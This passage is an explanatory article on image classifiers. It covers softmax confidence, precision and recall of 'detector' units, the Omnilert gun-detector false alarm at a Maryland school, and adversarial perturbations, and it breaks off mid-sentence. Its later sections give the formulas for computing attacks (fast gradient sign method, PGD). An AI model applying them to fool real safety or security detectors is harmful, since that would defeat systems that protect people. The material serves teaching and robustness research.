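# Adversarial perturbations in image classifiers, and why a detector trained on one category also fires on unrelated inputs

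## What an image classifier computes, and what it means to call part of it a detector

An image classifier is a program that gives a digital picture a score for each category on a fixed list, such as cat, dog or school bus. Most are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled example pictures rather than from hand-written rules. They can be very accurate on pictures that resemble the examples, but they can also give a category a high score when the picture contains nothing of the kind. This can happen with a photograph altered too slightly for a person to notice, with patterned noise, or with an object that fits no category on the list. Neuroscientists have run into a related puzzle in animals, where a nerve cell that seemed to respond to one kind of thing also responds to others. In both fields, people call the part that responds a "detector" of whatever they first found it responding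 to, such as cats or faces. How surprising the other responses are depends largely on what "detector" is taken to mean.

### From pixels to confidence

For the program, a picture is a long list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 50,176 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers in all. AlexNet, a network from 2012 that often gets the credit for starting the current era of neural-network research, takes pictures of this size. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe its layout. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network, the type that repeats small sets of weights across the whole picture.)

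The numbers pass through layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. This output is the unit's activity. In AlexNet's first layer, each unit covers a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, and the network applies the same 96 sets of weights all over the picture, so each set responds to one small pattern wherever it occurs. Four more layers of this type follow, then two layers of 4,096 units each, then a last layer of 1,000 units, one for each category. Only the units in the last layer have meanings assigned from the start. The units in the earlier layers are called hidden units. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. It may sit in one hidden unit or in a direction across many, and a layer can store more features than it has units, which is called superposition.

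Each unit in the last layer puts out a logit, the raw score of its category. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activities in the layer before and $\mathbf{w}_c$ the list of weights for category $c$, the logit is $z_c = \mathbf{w}_c \cdot \mathbf{h}$: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. The last layer has no cut-off at zero, so logits can be negative. A function called softmax then turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

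$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

People usually read $p_c$ as the classifier's confidence in category $c$. Here is the calculation for two pictures, using an invented classifier with three categories.

| Category | Logit, picture A | Confidence, picture A | Logit, picture B | Confidence, picture B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 0.844 | −4 | 0.844 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.114 | −6 | 0.114 |
| Truck | 0 | 0.042 | −7 | 0.042 |

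For picture A, the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 23.80, so the confidence for the top class is 20.09 / 23.80 = 0.844. Picture B has much weaker evidence for every class, with each logit seven lower, but its confidences are the same because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting seven from every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

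Picture B might be an airplane. The classifier has no output for "none of these", so all its confidence goes to cat, dog and truck. According to the review *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), softmax divides the entire space of possible inputs among a fixed number of classes, which leads to overconfident errors on outliers and new categories. In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the premise behind this design the "closed set assumption", meaning that no categories exist besides the ones on the list.

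An unfamiliar picture sometimes produces an even split, a third for each category, but it doesn't have to. Users also can't safely read an even split as "none of these", because a cat half hidden behind a dog can produce one too. Valdenegro-Toro shows results in which a network trained on handwritten digits had very low uncertainty on some pictures of clothing. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that treating an even split as a sign of unfamiliarity confuses doubt about which label is right with doubt about whether any label is right. They point out that a classifier for cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane if the airplane happens to have the features that separate cats from dogs.

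Using the layer before the logits does not always help either. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by how unusual their hidden activity was. The method scored 0.537, where guessing scores 0.5. Dogs and cats produced much the same activity because the task had not required the network to tell them apart. Li and colleagues find that adding an "other" category does not address the underlying problem. "Other" becomes one more category, and its meaning depends on the examples collected for it.

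### What training fixes and what it leaves open

The weights begin as random numbers. For each labelled picture, the training program computes a loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct category. For picture A, the loss is 0.17 if the label is "cat" and 3.17 if it is "truck". The program then works backwards through the layers to find whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this many times, using more than a million pictures in AlexNet's case. *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (2021) states the aim formally as finding the function with the lowest expected rate of wrong labels on examples drawn from the training distribution, meaning the kinds of image the training examples came from and how often each kind occurs. This aim does not cover outputs for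 images outside that distribution, but the finished weights still produce an output for every possible list of 150,528 numbers.

Valdenegro-Toro illustrates this with a network fitted to a sine wave between −π and π. The network's curve is close to the true one inside that range but diverges from it outside. He describes predictions outside the range as basically guessing, with failure almost guaranteed. That is probably too strong for images, since networks do classify some unfamiliar images correctly, but a low training loss does not guarantee that they will.

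### Adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that the classifier's output changes, although a person would still give the original answer. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the standard definition. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the original picture, as a list of numbers, and $f(\mathbf{x})$ the category that the classifier assigns to it. The attacker may add to $\mathbf{x}$ any list of changes $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ whose size is at most ε, so the set of allowed pictures is

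$$S_\varepsilon = \{\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta} \;:\; \|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_p \leq \varepsilon\}.$$

A picture $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta}$ in this set is an adversarial example if $f(\mathbf{x}') \neq f(\mathbf{x})$, and the added list $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the adversarial perturbation. This is the untargeted version, in which any change of category counts. In the targeted version, the attacker picks a category beforehand and needs $f(\mathbf{x}')$ to equal it.

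The subscript $p$ specifies how distance is measured. With $p = \infty$, the distance is the largest change to any single number, so if pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, each of the 150,528 numbers may move up or down by as much as 8. With $p = 2$, it is ordinary straight-line distance, which allows a large change in a few places or a tiny one everywhere. The formula does not require that a person would still give the same answer, and a small ε is a substitute for that condition. If ε is large enough, the set around a photograph of a cat includes photographs of dogs, and a classifier should change its output for those.

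An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that never or almost never appears in the training distribution. The definition doesn't involve an original picture or ε, and it doesn't require the classifier to be wrong. Li and colleagues separate two cases. In the first, the input still belongs to one of the classifier's categories, as when a cartoon cat is given to a network whose training images of cats were all photographs. In the second, the input belongs to none of them, as when an airplane is given to a classifier for cats and dogs. Whether an input is out of distribution depends on the training data, whereas whether it is adversarial depends on the particular classifier, so a perturbation that works on one network may fail on another.

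An adversarially perturbed picture can also be unlike the classifier's training data. Cameras do not produce the fine patterns that attackers compute, and Stevinson and colleagues note that an attacker can activate features in combinations that never occur in natural data. But an adversarial perturbation comes from a search for a change that defeats the classifier, while a stray object can appear in front of a camera without any attacker.

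### Precision and recall

A detector fires when its activity passes a threshold that somebody has chosen. Its precision is the share of firings in which the named thing is present. Its recall is the share of the thing's appearances on which the detector fires. Writing TP for correct firings, FP for false ones and FN for misses,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}.$$

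*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) gives an example of a rule that flags a visual feature from the activity of two units. The test set has 4,000 images with the feature. The rule fires on 2,900 of them and on 31 images without the feature, so its precision is 98.9% and its recall is 72.5%.

The two figures can differ much more for a single hidden unit. Gale and colleagues recorded how AlexNet's hidden units responded to the 721,536 pictures that the network classified correctly. One unit, fc6.1199, responded most strongly to monarch butterflies, which made up 1,241 of the pictures. The table shows that unit at two thresholds. The precision in the first row is calculated from Gale and colleagues' counts.

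| Threshold for unit fc6.1199 | Images that pass | Monarchs among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any activity above zero | about 121,600 | 1,169 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| The 60 strongest responses | 60 | 59 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

At the low threshold, the unit misses only 72 monarchs, but about 99% of its firings are for something else. These firings still carry some information, because monarchs are between five and six times as common among the images that pass as in the whole set. At the high threshold, nearly every firing is correct, but the unit misses 95% of the monarchs. Gale and colleagues found that almost all the firings were still false at the intermediate threshold that best balances hits against false alarms. The best unit they examined caught just 8% of its category before its first false alarm.

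Zhou and colleagues had earlier counted a unit as an object detector if more than three quarters of the 60 images that activated it most belonged to the same category. By that rule, unit fc6.1199 is a monarch detector. Gale and colleagues call this a mischaracterisation, though they grant that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is a matter of terminology.

Precision and recall also depend on the name being tested and on the choice of pictures. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) imagine six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that fires on the dogs and the cat. As a "pet detector", the unit has perfect precision and recall. As a "dog detector", it has perfect recall but a precision of two thirds, and as an "animal detector", it has perfect precision but a recall of one half. (Oikarinen and colleagues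 swap the two terms because they ask how well the name predicts the firing.) Removing the cat from the set makes "dog detector" a perfect description too, although the unit has not changed.

### Three readings of "X detector"

The makers of a household smoke detector design it to find smoke, and smoke sets it off in factory tests, but steam from a shower may set it off too. Whether it "detects smoke" depends on whether we mean what it was designed to find, how it responded in the tests, or everything that sets it off. The same is true of units and cells.

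Calling part of a classifier an "X detector" can mean that it fires on X in the training data or in another collection used for testing. This is the correlation reading, and precision and recall on that collection are enough to test it. It corresponds roughly to the loosest sense of "representation" in *Use and usability*, a review by Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word. In that sense, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, which is too much. For example, the classic "edge detectors" in the visual cortex are cells that respond to a bright patch beside a darker one. Baker and colleagues observe that such a cell could equally well represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a scrap of texture.

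On the selection reading, an X detector is something that a process of selection shaped to find X. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (Favela and Machery, 2023) describes a thing's function in this sense as what it does that explains why it exists, as pumping blood explains the heart. Evolution is the selection process for a cell, and training is the obvious candidate for a network. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection, though mutations are random while training moves the weights towards lower loss. A detector with a function can make mistakes. Suppose that a brain area responds to an electrical outlet just as it does to a face. Baker and colleagues argue that the response to the outlet is an error if the area's function is to find other people, but that without a function one could equally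 say the area correctly represents "face or outlet" (the disjunction problem in philosophy). However, what training selects for is less clear than it may seem, because the loss rewards correct labels on the training pictures, and a network can produce those labels by using anything that goes along with X in those pictures.

The exclusive reading is that only X fires the detector, whatever the input. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of features inside the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, tests a milder claim called specificity, which is that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. A second model rated how well samples of the text that activated a feature matched its description. These samples are good evidence about ordinary inputs, but they cannot cover every input, and one counterexample would refute the exclusive reading.

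None of the three readings addresses what the rest of the system does when the detector fires. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, stress that a unit's selectivity is distinct from its contribution to the output, and that selectivity has turned out to be a poor guide to a unit's importance for the task.

Specialists do not agree on a reading either. Favela and Machery surveyed 736 researchers, mostly neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers, about brain responses to faces. Psychologists were less willing to say that a brain area "represents" faces if it also responded to houses, while neuroscientists showed no significant difference. When an area that responds to faces responded once to a house, both groups were on average unwilling to call the response a mistake. On the selection reading, it would be a mistake if the area's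 function is to find faces. On the exclusive reading, it would show that the area was never a face detector, and on the correlation reading, it would slightly lower the area's precision. So when a classifier, a hidden unit or a nerve cell fires at something unrelated to its name, the question is which of these claims people meant by the name, and whether anyone had evidence for it.

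## A school gun detector that flagged a student with no gun

Omnilert, a security company in Virginia, sells software called Gun Detect, which looks for firearms in footage from ordinary security cameras. On 20 October 2025, it set off an alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, where four teenagers were waiting for a ride home after football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, was holding a bag of Doritos. Armed police arrived nineteen minutes after the alert and found no gun on any of the four. Nobody had altered the image to fool the detector, so the false alert did not come from an adversarial perturbation.

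An alert is supposed to pass through two rounds of human review. When the software's estimate of the threat passes a threshold, Omnilert's own monitoring staff look at the images before anything goes to the school, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). The district's safety staff then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, after which nothing more should happen, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Other administrators also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for awareness.

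According to the district's timeline, Omnilert sent the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer reached the school at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

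The principal had not noticed the cancellation. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated, and the local news site The Banner covered its findings in November 2025. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and paused the video to enlarge it. Investigators thought zooming in on a phone screen could make a user miss the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department.

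The four students sued on 17 November 2026. According to their complaint, summarised in Simpson's *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (2026), at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered them to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and one officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert." WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026) reports that body-camera footage shows the drawn guns and the handcuffing. Legal fault is still only alleged. The complaint, quoted in Griffith's *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (2026), accuses school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The students also accuse Omnilert of negligence and the police of an unlawful search.

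### What the software responded to

Most reports said the software mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and Omnilert's first explanation was similar. In October 2025, a spokesperson told The Banner that the bag had resembled a gun because of the lighting and other problems with the picture. He said the company's privacy policy prevented him from releasing the picture. Allen, who said police had shown it to him, disagreed that the bag resembled a gun: "It looked like a bag of chips."

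The Inspector General's office rejected the chip-bag explanation. According to The Banner, it wrote that the system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat", and that the perceived threat came from the student's hand movement, "including its position and angle". Investigators described an unidentified item near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle. Matthews reports that the office also cited the object's reflective properties, which makes its explanation closer to the company's.

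Both accounts are plausible. On a security camera, a handgun might look roughly like a tilted object at hip height with a bright edge. A chip bag alone is unlikely to be enough to trigger an alert, since the district has more than 7,000 cameras connected to the software and students presumably often eat chips in front of them.

But both accounts describe what was in the picture, and many things in it could have raised the score. To find out which did, someone would have to change one thing at a time and rerun the software. They could try the same hand empty, a phone in place of the bag, the bag at chest height, or the original frame with the bright edge darkened. None of the published accounts describes such a test, and outsiders would need both the image and the software to run one.

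Even a good test might not identify one feature as the cause of the false alarm. Suppose the software has two categories, "gun" and "no gun". In this invented example, the "gun" logit minus the "no gun" logit is −3 for an ordinary student. The hand's position adds 2.5 to that difference, and a bright edge on the object adds 2.7.

| What the camera picks up | "Gun" logit minus "no gun" logit | Confidence in "gun" |
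|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| Hand position only | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Bright edge only | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Both | 2.2 | 0.90 |

If the software sends an alert for scores above 0.5, removing either the hand position or the bright edge stops the alert. Someone who tested only one of them would wrongly conclude that it alone caused the alert. A real network could combine many more properties, and it may not simply add them together.

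Nobody had isolated what caused the alert, so neither "it detected a gun" nor "it detected a chip bag" is an established explanation. The first is false if it means that a gun was there. It could loosely mean that the picture had some property that goes with guns in the training images, but then we need to know which property. The second is right only if the software recognized the bag as a bag, and the bag may have mattered only as something shiny of about the right size. The people who reviewed the alert could tell that there was no gun without knowing what had triggered it.

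There is also a dispute about race, since all four students are Black. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the Inspector General's office found no evidence of bias, while Allen's grandfather still believes that the system singles out Black people. The office reasoned partly that the software doesn't consider race and analyzes only a moving object. This doesn't rule out bias, because a network that has no category for race can still respond to the contrast between an object and the skin around it. One alert can't settle whether the system is biased, and a better test would compare false-alarm rates for students with different skin tones in similar scenes.

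### What the official figures count

The Inspector General's office also examined how often the alerts led to action. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software initially flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required police notification. If both figures apply to the same stream of alerts, then of every 10,000 initial flags, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required notifying the police.

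The students' complaint cites the investigation for the claim that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives, but the figures don't fully support that. Matthews points out that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that warranted further inspection. A replica may need no police response once staff know what it is, but software that looks for gun-shaped objects has not malfunctioned by flagging one. A real gun in a police officer's holster might not require police notification either. Whether flagging a replica counts as correct depends on whether the software is named a "gun detector" or a "gun-shaped object detector", just as a unit's precision depended on whether it was named "dog" or "pet".

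The precision of Gun Detect is therefore not simply "under 1%". To calculate it, someone would have to record what was in the picture for each alert, using a definition fixed beforehand. The figures also don't measure recall, because they leave out guns that never set off an alert.

### Why rare guns make for many false alarms

A low share of real guns among the alerts is also what we should expect from a fairly accurate detector, because guns in schools are so rare. Suppose that one camera view in a million contains a gun. Suppose that the detector has a recall of 99%, and that it raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 views without a gun. These are invented figures, not Omnilert's. In 100 million views, we get:

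| | Views | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| With a gun | 100 | 99 |
| Without a gun | 99,999,900 | about 10,000 |

There are about 100 false alarms for each true one, and the precision is 99 / 10,099, or just under 1%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of views with a gun (the base rate), $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of gun-free views that set off an alarm, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

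The detector in this example is wrong on only about one view in 10,000, so a seller could truthfully advertise it as 99.99% accurate. A detector that never fired would be even more accurate. Raising the recall to 100% would hardly affect the precision. Cutting false alarms to one in 100,000 views would raise precision to about 9%, and half of the alerts would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to about one in a million. The simplest way to lower that rate is to raise the threshold, but then the detector misses more guns.

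The invented false-alarm rate is probably much too high for the real software. If the software checked one frame per second from each of 7,000 cameras, it would check about 25 million frames an hour, and one false alarm per 10,000 frames would mean about 2,500 an hour. The Banner reports that staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. Even after allowing for the 96% that Omnilert's monitors filter out, the real rate per frame must be far lower. Counting frames is crude because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, but software can still be right about almost every frame and produce mostly false alarms.

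### Why a 90% score is not a 90% chance of a gun

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, alleges in its press release *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) that the system reported to the school a 90% probability of a gun on campus. If so, a principal could easily have taken this to mean that the chance of a gun was nine in ten. Whether that would have been justified depends on how the software calculates the number.

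A figure like this often begins as a classifier's confidence score. Training adjusts the classifier so that its scores fit the training pictures. At best, the scores are calibrated for those pictures, so 90% of the pictures that score 90% contain guns. But if only one training picture in a million contained a gun, the detector would have too few examples to learn from. Developers therefore use a much higher proportion of gun pictures than a school camera would record, and the score reflects that higher proportion unless someone corrects for it.

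The correction is simplest in odds. A 90% score means odds of 9 to 1. If gun pictures look the same in training and at the school, and so do pictures without guns, then

$$\text{odds at the school} = \text{odds from the score} \times \frac{\text{odds of a gun in any school picture}}{\text{odds of a gun in any training picture}}.$$

With one gun per million views at the school, as before, a score of 90% would mean the following.

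| Training pictures that contain a gun | Chance of a gun at the school |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | about 1 in 111,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% |

The score means what it appears to mean only in the last row, but it still has some value in the others. In the middle row, it raises the probability of a gun to about 9,000 times what it was before. That is a good reason for a trained person to look at the picture, but not for sending armed officers before anyone has looked.

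Omnilert may already correct its scores for the base rate, and an alert that its monitors have forwarded is more likely to be real than an unreviewed flag. But that correction would not be enough if the school's pictures differ from the training pictures in other ways, because classifiers can be very confident about unfamiliar inputs. The practical way to find out how often a 90% score is right is to collect many alerts with that score and count how many involved a gun.

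### A missed gun and the case for human review

Omnilert accepts that its software will raise false alarms. In a statement carried by WCBM, the company apologised to the students but defended the system's design, in which trained staff check "anything that could be a firearm", because it said missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome.

Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a gun that its software allegedly missed. On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante. GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville* (2025) reported soon afterwards that the school's AI software had not detected the gun. A student injured in the attack sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging among other things that the company did not adequately disclose limitations involving camera placement, lighting, distance and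 the visibility of the weapon. Matthews notes that the allegations have not been established in court. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, the company could be liable for not disclosing known limitations even if the system worked as designed.

If no camera had a clear view of the handgun, the shooting lowers the software's recall over all guns in the building, but not its recall over guns visible on camera. A school that buys a gun detector probably cares about all guns in the building, while a developer testing the software on labelled pictures measures recall only for visible ones.

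Accepting many false alarms is reasonable as long as each one does little harm. If missing a gun is 10,000 times as bad as making trained staff look at a harmless picture, it is worth alerting them even when the chance of a gun is only slightly above one in 10,000. At Kenwood, the district's reviewers quickly cancelled the alert, as they were supposed to, and both the company and the district cite this in defence of human review. The district also maintained that the technology had worked as intended, and a county councilman said officials had shown him examples of the system helping to "prevent bad outcomes".

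However, Omnilert's monitors had already looked at the picture and passed it on. The cancellation then failed to stop the police response, so the consequences of this false alarm went far beyond two minutes of staff time. Even if only a small share of false alarms end with officers pointing guns at teenagers, accounting for that harm raises the sensible threshold.

The company's description also makes the software harder to fault. The Kenwood alert was an error if Gun Detect is a detector of guns, but it may have been correct if the software detects "anything that could be a firearm", since a bag of chips can look as if it could be a gun. The broader description is fair for a system that only sorts pictures for people to check. However, the system's precision by that definition is almost impossible to measure until someone specifies who has to think the object could be a firearm, and after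 how long a look.

Most of the proposed remedies concern what happens after an alert. The Inspector General's office recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and that the district review how many people receive alerts. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, on its case page *Omnilert*, recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and telling officers when a call began with an AI alert. The students want a court order that bars the county from using Gun Detect until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. These measures could keep a cancelled alert from reaching armed officers, but they would not change which images trigger the software.

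## Small perturbations that make a classifier call a panda a gibbon

Nobody could say what in the Kenwood picture had raised the gun detector's score, but an attacker who makes an adversarial perturbation computes the change and so knows exactly which pixel values are different and by how much. A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a panda can become almost certain that it shows a gibbon after a change too small to see.

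### The first perturbed images

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a picture a wrong label of their choosing. If $t$ is that label and $n$ is how many numbers the picture contains, the task is to

$$\text{minimise } \|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) = t \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta} \in [0,1]^n.$$

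The last condition keeps every number between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). An exact solution is too hard to compute for a deep network, so they used an approximate search that balanced the length of the change against the loss for the label $t$.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that a small change could make each network tested mislabel any picture tried. Changes to a series of unrelated photographs made AlexNet label them all "ostrich". These changes averaged about 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

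The altered pictures also fooled networks that weren't used to create them. Szegedy and colleagues split the training pictures of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They computed perturbations against two networks trained on one half, then gave the altered digits to a network trained on the other half. The table shows how often that network was wrong.

| What they added to the digits | Errors at a typical change of 0.06 per pixel | Errors at a typical change of 0.1 per pixel |
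|---|---|---|
| Perturbation computed for network A | 5.9% | 43% |
| Perturbation computed for network B | 5.1% | 22% |
| Random noise | 2.4% | 2.7% |

At the smaller size, the perturbations caused only about twice as many errors as noise did. Enlarging the noise made almost no difference, but the enlarged perturbations caused 8 to 16 times as many errors as noise. The networks had no training pictures in common, which suggests that the mistakes they shared were not accidents of a network's random starting weights or its particular training examples.

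Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the pictures a network gets wrong might lie in tiny pockets scattered through the space of possible pictures, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the real numbers. Test pictures would almost never land in a pocket, but every picture would have one close by. This could explain why the search always succeeded, but not why two networks would have pockets in the same places.

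### The panda and the gradient sign method

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a different explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, along with a method that replaces the long search with a single calculation. Training changes the weights to lower the loss. Their method leaves the weights alone and changes the picture to raise the loss:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L(\mathbf{x}, y)\big).$$

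Here $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss. The gradient, $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L$, has one entry for each number in the picture, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so every number in the picture moves up or down by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method.

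Their best-known example used GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, and a photograph of a panda. According to *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the pictures, GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%. The formula for altering the photograph only makes "panda" a worse answer; it doesn't specify a replacement, and "gibbon" happened to be the category that gained.

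For the panda, ε was 0.007, about one brightness step on the scale GoogLeNet uses for its inputs. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* adds that the change was too small to alter the 8-bit values that ordinary image files store. Saving the altered panda as such a file would therefore have erased the perturbation. Later tests generally allow larger changes, which survive saving.

The attack also fooled networks on most images in two other datasets. On the MNIST digits, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to a quarter of the full brightness range. A change of that size is visible, but a person can still read the digits because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink. One network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten categories, another network mislabelled 87.15%, again with average confidence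 above 96%.

### Why direction matters more than size

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. Suppose that a classifier computes the "gibbon" logit minus the "panda" logit as one weighted sum of the numbers in the picture. With the weights in a list $\mathbf{w}$, a perturbation changes the result from $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ to

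$$\mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{w} \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}.$$

If no number may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker increases the sum most by raising every number with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowering every number with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. Each change then adds $\varepsilon$ times the size of the weight to the sum. With $n$ numbers and weights of average size $m$, the sum rises by $\varepsilon m n$.

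For a picture with 150,528 numbers, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.007, each number contributes 0.00007, but together they shift the result by 150,528 × 0.00007, or about 10.5. Softmax exponentiates its inputs, so a shift of 10.5 multiplies the odds of gibbon against panda by nearly 38,000, turning odds of 1 to 1,000 into about 38 to 1.

Suppose that each number still moves by 0.007, but a coin toss decides whether it goes up or down. About half the contributions are positive and half negative, so they nearly cancel. The sum of $n$ random signs typically has a size of about $\sqrt{n}$, which here is 388. The shift is therefore about 388 × 0.00007, or 0.03, and it is as likely to favour panda as gibbon.

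| Signs of the change | Largest change to any number | Straight-line length | Shift towards gibbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the weights | 0.007 | 2.7 | 10.5 |
| Random | 0.007 | 2.7 | typically 0.03, either way |
| Opposite to the weights | 0.007 | 2.7 | −10.5 |

The two changes are the same size by both measures of distance, so only their direction explains the different results. For random signs to produce a typical shift of 10.5, ε would have to be about 2.7, which is impossible because the whole range from black to white is only about 1.8 on this scale.

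Szegedy and colleagues had seen the same contrast with images of digits. When they added so much random noise that people could hardly read the digits, a network still classified half of them correctly. It classified none correctly when they instead added perturbations about one-sixteenth as large that were computed for that network.

A perturbation doesn't have to match the weights well. If 60% of the signs are right and 40% are wrong, a fifth of the full shift remains. That is 2.1 in this example, or almost 80 times the typical effect of random signs. This may explain transfer. If two networks learn roughly similar weights from different pictures of the same things, a perturbation computed for one will partly match the other.

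### Several small steps

The gradient sign method relies on the gradient at the original picture. In a weighted sum, the gradient is the same everywhere, so one step is enough. In a deep network, units switch on and off as the picture changes, and the gradient changes with them. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. A single step is

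$$\mathbf{x}^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(\mathbf{x}^{(k)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L(\mathbf{x}^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{x}^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ steps and α is the step size. The symbol Π stands for the projection, which puts any number that has moved more than ε from its original value back at the limit.

Suppose one pixel value is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, it must stay between 92 and 108, and with α = 2, each step moves it by at most 2. The calculation starts at a random point in that range, say 105. If raising the pixel raises the loss, the value goes to 107. Another step up would take it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108. By then the other pixels have changed too, and raising this one may now lower the loss. If so, the next step takes it down to 106. Each step updates every number in the picture at once. Mądry and colleagues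 used 7 such steps for training on CIFAR-10 and up to 20 for testing.

PGD can stop at a perturbation that is only the worst in its neighbourhood, even if a much worse one exists elsewhere in the allowed range. To see how often this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the calculation from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the losses were nearly the same. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network able to resist PGD should resist any attack that relies on gradients alone, though isolated worse perturbations could still exist.

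### Training on perturbed images, and what it costs

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means also training the network on perturbed pictures with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST with the gradient sign method, giving equal weight to the loss on the original and altered digits. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network was still very confident when it was wrong. Training with random noise barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Given the arithmetic above, this is probably because random noise almost never points in a harmful direction.

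However, a network can learn to resist one kind of attack and remain open to others. Mądry and colleagues found that when ε was large, networks trained on one-step perturbations had no resistance to PGD. A one-step attack produces such a limited set of perturbations that the network can fit those in particular. They therefore trained against PGD itself:

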